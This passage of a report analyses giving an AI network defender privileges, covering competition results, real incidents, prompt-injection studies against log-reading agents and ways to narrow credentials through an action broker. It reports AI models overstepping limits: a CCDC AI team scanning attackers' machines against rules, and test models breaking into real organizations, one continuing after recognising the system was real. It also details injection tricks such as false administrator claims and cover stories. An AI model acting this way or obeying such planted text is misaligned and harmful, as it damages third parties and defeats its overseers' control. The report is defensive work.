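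Another easy restriction would be to let the teams' Claude credentials send new requests but not read old conversations. During the March regional, an attacker broke into the teams' routers, reached the machines that held the credentials, and used the credentials to read every conversation the teams had had with Claude. With this restriction, the attacker could not have used them to read the teams' past plans, and the teams would probably have lost no points.

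Limiting shutdowns is harder. Suppose attackers have compromised all ten services, and each takes 15 minutes to clean. If the agents may stop only one service at a time, they need two and a half hours, rather than the 15 minutes it would take to clean all ten at once. The lost uptime is the same, about 0.8 points under the weights above. But the attackers keep some of their access for much longer and may use it to get back into services the agents have already cleaned.

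If the alarm is false, the limit reduces the points lost. Shutting down all ten services for an hour loses about 3 points, while shutting down one loses 0.3 and gives the agents a chance to find that it was clean. The limit would have made the March outage much smaller, but only if the agents had given up administrator rights on the servers, because an administrator can stop a service in many other ways, such as turning off the machine.

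Removing rights over the directory would probably have done the most harm. At the national final, UT San Antonio lost its main identity systems and had to rebuild them from scratch while injects kept arriving. A team without top administrators' rights would have had to ask the organizers for help and lose points, or leave the systems down. Claude's team had little human help, so nobody else was available to do the rebuilding. CCDC scores don't show how many points a team would lose by leaving such work to a human administrator, because no team competed with fewer rights.

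### AI in NATO's Locked Shields 2026

Locked Shields is a yearly exercise in which multinational teams defend simulated national systems against live attacks. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs it from Tallinn. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. According to SecurityWeek, the 16 teams in April 2026 had to protect several systems, including air defense and electronic voting.

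A representative of the center told Janes, a defense publication, that language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). The published accounts don't describe an AI team with the full network control that Claude had at CCDC.

The most specific independent account concerns the Partners' Run, a full rehearsal held in March 2026 with 16 teams and about 6,000 attacks. Pihelgas (2026), a member of a joint research team that has tested AI there for years, says the team explored using agents to sort alerts, add background information, rank incidents by their likely effect on services and do repetitive investigation, which would let people concentrate on decisions. Most of these tasks need broad visibility but no permission to change machines.

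In one experiment, several hosts had the same flaw, and each host's agent found it separately, at a different time. Pihelgas thinks sharing their findings could have made detection much faster. In the 1,000-host company, an agent that found the intruder's malware on one laptop could tell the others what to look for without gaining any rights over their machines.

*Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026), from the vendor Alias Robotics, reports that the company's "semi-autonomous" system supported over 60 analysts in the main exercise and enabled the recovery of a fully compromised cloud environment in 14 minutes. Rebuilding a cloud environment requires extensive access rights, but the company doesn't say whether the AI or the analysts held them. It says people oversaw every action, so the 14 minutes may include their decisions. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figure.

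## What happens when a privileged defender errs or is taken over

A defender with broad access can cause damage in four ways: by making a mistake, by falling under an attacker's control, by acting on false information an attacker planted, or by acting on systems outside its remit. A company has to deal with the damage itself, whereas a competition team that breaks its own network loses points and the organizers rebuild everything for the next event. The largest failures so far involved ordinary security and management software, which already has much of the access an autonomous defender would need.

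### Mistakes: the CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of its EDR sensor program, and much more often sends sensors small "channel files" that tell them how to recognize new attack techniques. On July 19, 2024, it sent a channel file that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems went into restart loops.

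The cause was a miscount. As The Hacker News (2024) explains, CrowdStrike had added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The fault stayed hidden until July 19:

1. Earlier rules based on the template accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it.
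2. The new file contained a rule that did check the 21st input.
3. CrowdStrike's validation program assumed that all 21 inputs would be present, and approved the file.
4. On each Windows host, the sensor looked for the 21st input, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed.

The sensor made the invalid memory read inside the kernel, where such an error stops the whole machine. If an ordinary application had made the same error, Windows would have closed it and kept running. The sensor also loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction.

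CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which helped only the machines that hadn't yet received it. On most of the others, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online ten days later. Linux and macOS machines kept working because, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes, they don't use that file.

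CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, which the company says outside experts reviewed, concludes that an attacker could not use the same bug to take over a machine because the bug could only cause a crash.

CrowdStrike has since fixed the count and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing channel files in stages and let customers control when their machines receive them. Before the outage, customers could delay new versions of the sensor but not channel files. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring security vendors in its partner program to release updates gradually, and introduced a Windows 11 feature that can download a repair to a machine that won't start. Microsoft's project to move sensors out of the kernel, the slowest of these changes, would prevent this type of crash from stopping the machine.

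A staged rollout limits the damage from a bug that testing missed. Suppose the 1,000-host company installs each new file on 10 hosts, waits an hour, installs it on 100 more, waits another hour and then installs it on the rest. A file like CrowdStrike's would stop 10 machines. If each takes 15 minutes to repair by hand, the repairs would take two and a half hours of work instead of 250. But 890 hosts would get each new detection rule two hours late, which could matter if an attack using the technique it detects is already spreading. The first 10 hosts should include both servers and laptops, since a fault may affect only one kind of machine.

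An autonomous defender's model and instructions need the same precaution. Replacing the language model behind a defender may change its behavior on every host at once, even though no sensor file has changed.

### Mistakes of judgment

A defender can also make bad decisions even when all its software works. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this in a simulated company with 200 employees and infrastructure modelled on Google's published designs. When software acted directly on a language model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, but the median delay rose to 28.7 minutes and staff had to do 76 reviews a day instead of 6.

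In a simulation with dozens of attacks a day, about 2 of the 16 daily automatic actions targeted legitimate activity that resembled an attack. Attacks are much rarer at a real company, so the share of mistaken actions there would probably be higher.

The models also overlooked attacks. Canale had them filter the alerts from an earlier detection stage, and they dismissed about 90% of the false alarms. But they dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected, so no analyst would have seen those attacks. In the 1,000-host company, wrongly isolating a laptop interrupts one employee's work, but closing the only alert about the administrator's stolen credential by mistake could let the intruder reach step 7.

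### Capture: using the tool's own reach

An attacker who takes over a management tool doesn't need to break into the machines it manages. SolarWinds, a US software company, sold a network-monitoring product called Orion, which often held credentials for the equipment it monitored. In 2020 attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted hidden code into Orion while SolarWinds was building it, so the infected updates carried the company's genuine signature. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed them. US officials estimated that the attackers went further into the networks of only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

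A staged rollout would have done little against this attack. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a customer who tried the update on 10 machines for an hour would have seen nothing wrong.

Kaseya's VSA is a tool that IT service firms use to manage their customers' computers. In July 2021, a criminal group called REvil exploited flaws in VSA servers and used the product's normal software-distribution function to install ransomware. Kaseya said the attack directly affected fewer than 60 of its customers but harmed up to 1,500 businesses whose computers those customers managed. The ransomware arrived in a VSA folder that Kaseya had advised customers to exempt from antivirus scans.

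In March 2026 attackers wiped devices at Stryker, a US medical technology company. Stryker has confirmed some details, which ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026) summarizes: the attack hit internal Microsoft-based systems and erased data on numerous employee devices, with no evidence of malware. Stryker said its medical devices were unaffected, but its electronic ordering system went down and customers had to order through sales representatives. Stryker also reported the attack to the US securities regulator, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

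The attackers' method is less certain. An anonymous source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to send a remote-wipe command to all connected devices. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, cites a source who told the news site BleepingComputer the same thing and put the number of devices in the thousands. The two outlets may have relied on the same person. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, but it had a reason to exaggerate.

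The use of Intune would explain why Stryker found no malware. A wipe command from a management console is a legitimate instruction, so an EDR sensor is unlikely to block it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns of a similar problem with AI agents. An attacker who steals an agent's keys acts under a trusted identity, so the records look normal and the company takes longer to notice.

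The damage depends on which permission the attacker gains. An attacker who stole the 1,000-host company's isolation token could cut off every host, but staff could reconnect them. An attacker with permission to wipe devices could destroy any data on them that the company hadn't backed up.

A limit on bulk actions helps because a company rarely needs to wipe many machines at once. If the console blocked more than 20 wipes an hour without a second administrator's approval, an intruder would need 50 hours to wipe 1,000 hosts, and staff would very likely notice before then. The limit has to run somewhere the captured account can't change it, for instance in a separate service that holds the credential.

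### Manipulation: writing to the defender through its own records

A language-model defender reads records that attackers partly write. The company's web server logs the address each visitor requests and the name their browser gives, and the directory logs the username typed at each login attempt. An intruder on a laptop can choose the names of files and new accounts, and anyone can send an email. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker uses text like this to give instructions to the model, which receives evidence and instructions as the same kind of text.

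In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour lists four things an attacker can do this way: keep detections from reaching an analyst, divert investigations to decoys, prevent the defender from finishing its analysis, and run commands of the attacker's choosing.

**Making an attack look harmless.** In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on made-up security logs. They gave it 200 log entries for each combination of attack, task and defense, 120 of which recorded an attack and contained planted text.

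Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as benign, but text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator did so 68% of the time. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict corrupted 96% of them, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down. A monitoring system that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these corrupted summaries.

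**Making the defender run a command.** In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) asked eight models to diagnose faults in a cloud system and gave them tools to run commands as well as read logs. He planted 32 malicious commands in the logs and error reports, most written to look like ordinary repair advice, and tried each one five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. The table shows how often each model tried to run the planted command exactly as written.

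| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Recognizing the trick didn't always keep a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, changing a production setting. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials even when the logs were harmless. Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and most of these models are no longer among the strongest.

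**Suggesting a harmful repair.** Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, built an automated attack on agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. The attacker needs no login and doesn't know which model the company uses. The attack software sends faulty requests to a public website so that the error logs record a false explanation and a plausible repair, such as returning to an older version of the database. It then causes enough errors to trigger the agent. If the agent installs the older version, the attacker breaks in through a known flaw in it. The agent may never see anything that looks like an instruction, and a human engineer who reviews the repair may also find it reasonable.

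The CCDC agents that shut down their own services after a hint from the attackers may have made a similar mistake.

### Which countermeasures worked

Filters that look for prompt injection performed badly. Shah ran the planted text through products from Microsoft and Google and an open-source classifier, and none caught more than 1 of the 32 items. The filters detected the same text when he removed the surrounding log format. Pasquini and colleagues also got past filters from Microsoft and Meta.

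Warning the model helped, but less than a company would want. When Pandey and Bhujang labelled each field and told the model to treat its contents as untrusted, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time instead of 68%. Under their strictest defense, which also forced the answer into a fixed form, 33% succeeded. But the strictest defense worked best on average across all their attacks and tasks, reducing the success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

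Removing the attacker's text before the model reads it seems more promising. Pasquini and colleagues' defense uses the fixed structure of logs to strip out user-supplied text, and they report that it blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at finding faults. But a security defender sometimes needs the text an intruder typed, because a malicious command line may be the only sign of the attack.

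Canale shows why any defense needs testing against an attacker who can try again. Fixed strings of instructions almost never worked in the simulation. A second model then wrote cover stories into the fields an attacker controls and revised them after each verdict. A typical story claimed that the reliability team had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Against a small Gemini model, the stories succeeded in 22% of cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against the stronger Gemini 4, they succeeded in 17% at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise the rate.

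Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't protect it from an intruder's cover story, because the story is data and could be true. A defender would have to check the story against a record the intruder can't edit, such as the repair schedule.

In Canale's complete system, fixed rules send the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only when its stated confidence is high. In the first three simulated periods, 80% of detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's conclusion. The adaptive attacker targeted seven of the remaining attacks and hid none of them. It got the model to close two alerts, but each attack had also raised an alert elsewhere that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven cases are too few to establish a success rate. In three later periods, the model also dismissed four attacks without any manipulation.

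Fixed rules can limit actions in the same way, but a command on the permitted list can still be aimed at the wrong machine. For example, the list would allow a command to isolate the 1,000-host company's order server. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* names a response against a healthy machine as one of the attacker's goals. Such a response is most dangerous when the machine controls physical equipment.

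None of these experiments measures how often such attacks succeed against deployed defenders. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that Pasquini and colleagues tested operations agents directly, but that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

ASD's ACSC and its partner government agencies say organizations should never give AI agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk tasks. In one of their examples, an insider asks an agent that installs patches on every device to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Taken literally, the advice would rule out an autonomous defender that can contain a domain controller.

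### Scope: three real organizations entered during tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The tests involved attack rather than defense, and each model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, it had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

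- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a production database. It recognized in all four that the system was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had worked out that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
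- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the application had nothing to do with the exercise.

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company and automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5's package stole credentials from this scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. The scanner had more access than it needed to read hostile files. Neither its owner nor the other organization Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

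Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to the faulty test setup. It says the newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The models also ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its public products and says would have blocked this behavior.

The incidents show that a capable model can act on a false description of its surroundings even when it sees evidence against it. A company could easily give its defender such a description. Suppose the 1,000-host company has a permanent link to a parts supplier but tells its defender that every machine it can reach belongs to the company. If the intruder moved to the supplier's server, the defender might log in with an administrator's password that happened to work there too and start deleting files. The incidents can't show how often a defender would leave its own network,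 because nobody had asked the models involved to protect anything or told them which systems were off limits.

Clearer instructions would help, and Anthropic thinks they might have prevented the incidents. But a model may break explicit rules, as the AI team at CCDC did when it scanned the attackers' machines. So the company also needs a firewall that blocks the defender's connections to outside systems and that the defender can't edit.

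### The damage at the 1,000-host company

A bad update and a captured wipe permission can each stop all 1,000 hosts, but the update leaves the files in place. Manipulation may affect only one machine, unless the planted text hides an attack that then encrypts the rest. Of the four failures, only acting out of scope can cause damage that isn't limited by the company's size.

| Failure | Worst likely damage | Main safeguard |
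|---|---|---|
| Mistake in an update | Every Windows host stops until someone repairs it, with little lasting data loss | Staged rollout, starting with a few hosts of each kind |
| Capture | The intruder wipes every host the defender can wipe, and only backups survive | A limit on bulk actions that the defender's account can't change |
| Manipulation | The defender isolates a healthy server, or closes the alert that would have stopped the ransomware | Fixed rules on which alerts the model may close and which machines it may act on |
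| Action out of scope | The defender damages a supplier's or a stranger's systems | A firewall outside the defender's control that blocks connections to them |

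## How the defender's credentials can be narrowed

A company can limit the damage a hijacked defender can do by giving it weaker credentials. Each method below reduces what an intruder would gain by capturing the defender, but doesn't make a language model harder to fool. Some also reduce what the defender can do to stop an attack.

### What each method takes away

Suppose the 1,000-host company runs three agents: one sorts alerts, one isolates hosts and one disables accounts. If all three log in with the same account, an intruder who captures the alert-sorting agent can also isolate hosts and disable accounts. Separate accounts, each with the rights for one job, prevent this and let investigators see which agent did what. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST staff members, warns that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to tell who acted. ASD's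 ACSC and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents and their keys, and refusing access to any agent not listed.

Separate accounts help less if the agents trust one another. An intruder who controls the alert-sorting agent could use it to tell the isolating agent that a healthy server is infected. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such risks at the design stage by examining how several agents' permissions combine.

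Separating reading from acting matters most for a language model, because an intruder can plant instructions in the records it reads. One agent would read the raw logs and have no permission to change anything. A second agent would make the changes, but would receive only a short request in a fixed form, such as "isolate laptop 412". The intruder's text could still cause a false request, but it couldn't pass its own commands to the second agent.

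Many agents log in with an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it. NIST notes that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the agent instead uses tokens that expire after 15 minutes, a stolen token works for at most that long. Short-lived tokens don't stop an intruder who controls the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new ones.

Just-in-time access withholds a right until the defender has a reason to use it. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons. The right to isolate a laptop might begin when the laptop's sensor raises an alert and end 15 minutes later. Something other than the defender has to grant the right. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend checking permission at every request. If the system checks only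 when the agent starts, an intruder can use a permission that should have lapsed.

The company can limit the defender's credentials to certain types of machine, which protects the hosts whose loss would do the most harm. For example, the defender might be able to isolate any employee's laptop but not the order server or the domain controller.

Caps limit how much damage the defender can do before someone notices. With a cap of ten isolations an hour, an intruder with the isolation token would need 100 hours to cut off all 1,000 hosts, instead of about ten minutes. But if ransomware reached 60 laptops at once, the defender could isolate only ten and would need a person to raise the cap for the other 50.

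The company can require a second approver for the most powerful actions, such as wiping machines, so that an attacker who captures one account can't carry them out alone. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Using several agents adds little protection if they run the same model on the same logs, because the same planted text could fool them all.

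The defender also shouldn't be able to edit the record of its own actions. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. After a hijacking, staff can use a protected log to see what they have to undo, though the log doesn't prevent the damage.

### One request through an action broker

Security products don't always offer these limits, but the company can add its own with an action broker, a separate service that holds the powerful credentials and carries out only requests that pass fixed rules.

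Suppose the defender sees that a program on laptop 412 has searched the memory for credentials, as in step 3 of the attack:

1. The agent asks the broker to isolate laptop 412 and cites alert 7731. The agent's own token lets it send requests to the broker but not to the EDR console.
2. The broker checks that the agent is in the registry and that its role includes requesting isolation.
3. The broker looks up the target in the company's inventory. Laptop 412 is an employee's computer, so the rules allow isolation. The broker would refuse a request to isolate the order server or a supplier's machine.
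4. The broker checks the rate. It has isolated three hosts in the past hour, and the cap is ten.
5. The broker checks the evidence by fetching alert 7731 from the EDR console. The alert exists, names laptop 412 and is four minutes old.
6. The broker sends the isolation order with its own credential, which the agent never sees.
7. The broker waits until the console shows that the laptop is isolated, records the request and the result in a log the agent can't edit, and informs the agent.

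*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) explains why a check like step 5 is necessary. Rules about tools and targets can permit a request even when the evidence for it is out of date or of unknown origin.

Companies can't assume that the software they use to build agents includes such checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks. The frameworks restricted which tools an agent was offered but by default didn't check whether each use was authorized.

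The broker now holds the dangerous credentials, so the company has to protect it as carefully as a domain controller. It should still be easier to protect than the agent, because it follows fixed rules and doesn't have to interpret text an intruder wrote.

An intruder who hijacks the agent can still misuse any request the rules allow. To get a healthy laptop isolated, the intruder could attack it clumsily enough to set off a real alert, then have the agent cite that alert. The cap would limit this to ten laptops an hour. The intruder could also make the agent ignore laptop 412. A broker can't act on a request the agent never makes, so the company still needs rules that send the most serious alerts to people whatever the agent concludes.

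The agent may also find credentials that nobody gave it. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may use forgotten credentials to gain more rights. A network defender is especially likely to find credentials in the memory and logs it examines. A separate tool could search the memory and report only which account is affected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting what a tool returns to the model, as well as which tools the model can use.

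### Tests of privilege control

Language-model agents often use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", add-on packages that teach an agent a task, and found that 6,590 of them, almost 10%, took actions the task didn't require. Its restrictions prevented about 89% of the excessive actions it had triggered in tests, without stopping the agents from completing legitimate tasks.

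*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks every action an agent attempts against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may use with it, and the software blocks any action that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

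A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then checks mathematically whether the new rules allow any action that the current ones don't. If they allow nothing new, they take effect automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Planted text may lead the model to propose a looser rule, but that rule can't take effect without approval.

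Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of everyday tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both ran the agent and wrote the rules. To imitate a careless user, the test software approved every proposed change. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

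No AgentDojo attack succeeded when the researchers simulated a careful person reviewing the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to check. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. They were less useful when the rules were fixed at the start, because an agent sometimes learns what a task requires only partway through.

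These results probably overstate how much Progent would protect a network defender. The researchers excluded two attacks as out of scope because they persuaded the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. The equivalent attack on a network defender, persuading it to isolate a healthy laptop instead of the infected one, is one of the main dangers. Progent also doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a report that calls an intrusion harmless. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write rules like Progent's by hand.

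*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works much like an action broker. It holds the user's credentials, calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan, asks the user to grant any that are missing, and forwards only permitted requests. The researchers generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. They measured excess permissions, delay and the burden on users, but not how often attacks succeeded.

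MiniScope compares its calculation with language models asked to choose the smallest set of permissions themselves. Leading commercial models chose correctly 70–83% of the time, and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope's calculation added only 1–6% to the time a task took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A defender that had to wait for a person that often would lose much of its speed.

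MiniScope treats a permission as more sensitive if it covers more tools. This works reasonably well for email, but the permission to wipe a laptop may cover a single command and be far more dangerous than one that covers dozens of ways to read logs. A company would have to rank a defender's permissions by the damage they could do instead. MiniScope also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission the user has already granted.

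Neither system has been tested on an agent that defends a network. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should also measure how often such systems refuse legitimate actions and how much delay they cause. Those figures matter more for a defender than for an email assistant, because ransomware can spread while the defender waits.

### Can a defender follow the official advice?

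The six agencies behind the guidance come from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. ASD's ACSC and its partners divide the risks of AI agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** The company sets the agent up insecurely, for instance by failing to separate it from other systems.
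- **Behavior:** The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent that has to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** An error or attack spreads between connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** Nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an action.

The agencies also recommend that agents never change their own privileges, and that any rights one agent passes to another expire and be recorded. They advise companies to give agents little access at first and expand it gradually.

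A defender behind a broker could follow nearly all of this advice, as well as the advice never to give agents unrestricted access. The agencies also warn against "broad" access, and it is debatable whether the defender's access would still be broad. It could isolate any of several hundred laptops, but only a few at a time and only with evidence.

An autonomous defender could not meet the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because even a defender that only reads logs handles sensitive data. But the agencies also describe how to approve high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect some companies to use agents for riskier tasks. They recommend their cautious approach until security practices and standards mature.

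A company that wants to follow the guidance more closely could let the language model investigate and recommend, and use a conventional program with fixed rules to carry out the isolation. The guidance mainly covers agents built on language models, so it would largely not apply to the isolation program. The language model would still read sensitive records.

NIST is working on more detailed guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It lists security agents as a possible test case and notes that the sensitive data involved raises the risk. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk scheduled for November, reports more than 600 formal responses. The project is still collecting comments, according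 to the web page of the NIST center in charge (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*), so companies can't yet follow a finished NIST design.

### The company's permissions before and after

The table applies these methods to the 1,000-host company. The caps are only examples, and a real company would set its own caps based on its records.

| Job | Before narrowing | After narrowing | What a hijacked agent could still do |
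|---|---|---|---|
| Read alerts and logs | Permanent access to the whole log store | A read-only account limited to the last 30 days | Reveal recent records, including much of the network's layout |
| Examine a suspect host | Permission to fetch files and run scripts on any host | Fixed queries through the broker, only on hosts with a recent alert | Learn what is running on those hosts |
| Isolate a host | Permission to isolate or release any host | Isolation through the broker of up to ten employees' computers an hour, with a recent alert for each; only people can release them | Cut off up to ten computers an hour |
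| Contain a stolen account | Permission to contain any account | Up to three accounts an hour through the broker, with a recent alert for each | Lock out a few people, possibly including administrators |
| Close an ordinary employee's account | Permission to disable and re-enable accounts, end sessions and reset passwords | Disabling accounts and ending sessions through the broker, up to five an hour | Lock out up to five employees an hour |
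| Disable or reset a top administrator's account | Domain administrator rights | No access; a human administrator does it | Mislead the administrator |
| Restore weakened antivirus settings | Permission to edit the settings for every host | Permission to ask the broker to restore the last version that staff approved | Undo a recent change that staff haven't yet approved |
| Wipe a laptop | Permission to wipe any laptop | Permission to propose a wipe, which two people must approve | Submit false proposals |

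A company can sometimes narrow an access right and still let the defender do the task that required it. In the antivirus row, for example, the defender needs to undo the intruder's changes in step 6, but it doesn't need to write new settings.

A defender with narrowed credentials can't cut off the domain controller, the step that stopped the encryption in the Akira attack. The company could rely on its EDR product's automatic partial block instead, but that works only if the product detects the attack.

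### When an attack needs an action nobody listed

A broker can carry out only the actions programmed into it. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. This unpredictability is the main objection to narrowing a defender's credentials, because intruders look for methods that companies haven't prepared for.

Suppose the intruder gets into the software that manages the company's virtual servers and starts deleting them. The defender sees the deletions in the log, but the broker has no command for ending an administrator's session in that software. A capable agent with full administrator rights might have worked out how to end the session.

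The company can prepare useful responses without foreseeing every attack. An intruder with a new method usually still needs an account and a network connection, and the defender can often take those away without understanding the method. In this example, the defender could isolate the laptop the intruder is using. That would fail if the intruder were working from a server the broker won't isolate, or from a machine outside the company.

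A company can keep an emergency account with full administrator rights for cases that the agent's narrower credentials don't cover. People should control this account, not the agent. If the agent could use it whenever it judged a situation serious enough, an intruder could unlock it by planting a convincing description of an emergency. The company might keep the login key in a safe, require two people to fetch it, alert several managers to every login, and replace the key after each use.

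The emergency account also protects the company from its own defender. A faulty or hijacked defender could contain several administrators' accounts and leave nobody able to reverse the damage. The emergency account therefore has to be exempt from the defender's control, which means the defender can't contain it if an intruder steals it.

This danger is realistic, as the students' spare domain administrator account showed at the 2026 collegiate final. An intruder could also stage an emergency to make staff use the account on an infected machine, then copy the credential from memory as in step 3. Staff should therefore use the account only from a computer reserved for it.

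Emergency accounts are also slow to use. If two people need 20 minutes to open the safe and log in, the intruder could delete most of the virtual servers first. A defender with full rights might stop the intruder in time, but a hijacked one could delete the servers itself. It is hard to estimate which is more likely at a particular company, and the published tests don't compare the two.

The company can shorten the delay by having staff practice opening the account. Practice also shows whether the key still works and whether the people who know the procedure have left. After a real emergency, the company can add the missing command to the broker, with separate limits on that command's targets and rate.

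## Which actions the defender may take without human approval

A company that has narrowed its defender's credentials still has to decide which of the actions they allow need a person's approval. An intruder can move further into the network while the defender waits. If the defender acts without approval, nobody catches a mistake until it has interrupted someone's work.

### How fast attackers and people move

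Several security companies time the intrusions they investigate. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to the first move to another machine. In the attack on the 1,000-host company, this runs from step 1 to step 4. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) reports a similar measure from its customers' incidents. Sophos (2026) studied 661 cases from the year to October 2025 and timed how long intruders took to reach the directory server, which is step 5. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) surveyed security teams about how long they spend investigating an alert.

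| Interval | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| First access to a second machine, 2025 | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| First access to a second machine, 2025 | 34 minutes on average, 4 minutes at the fastest | ReliaQuest |
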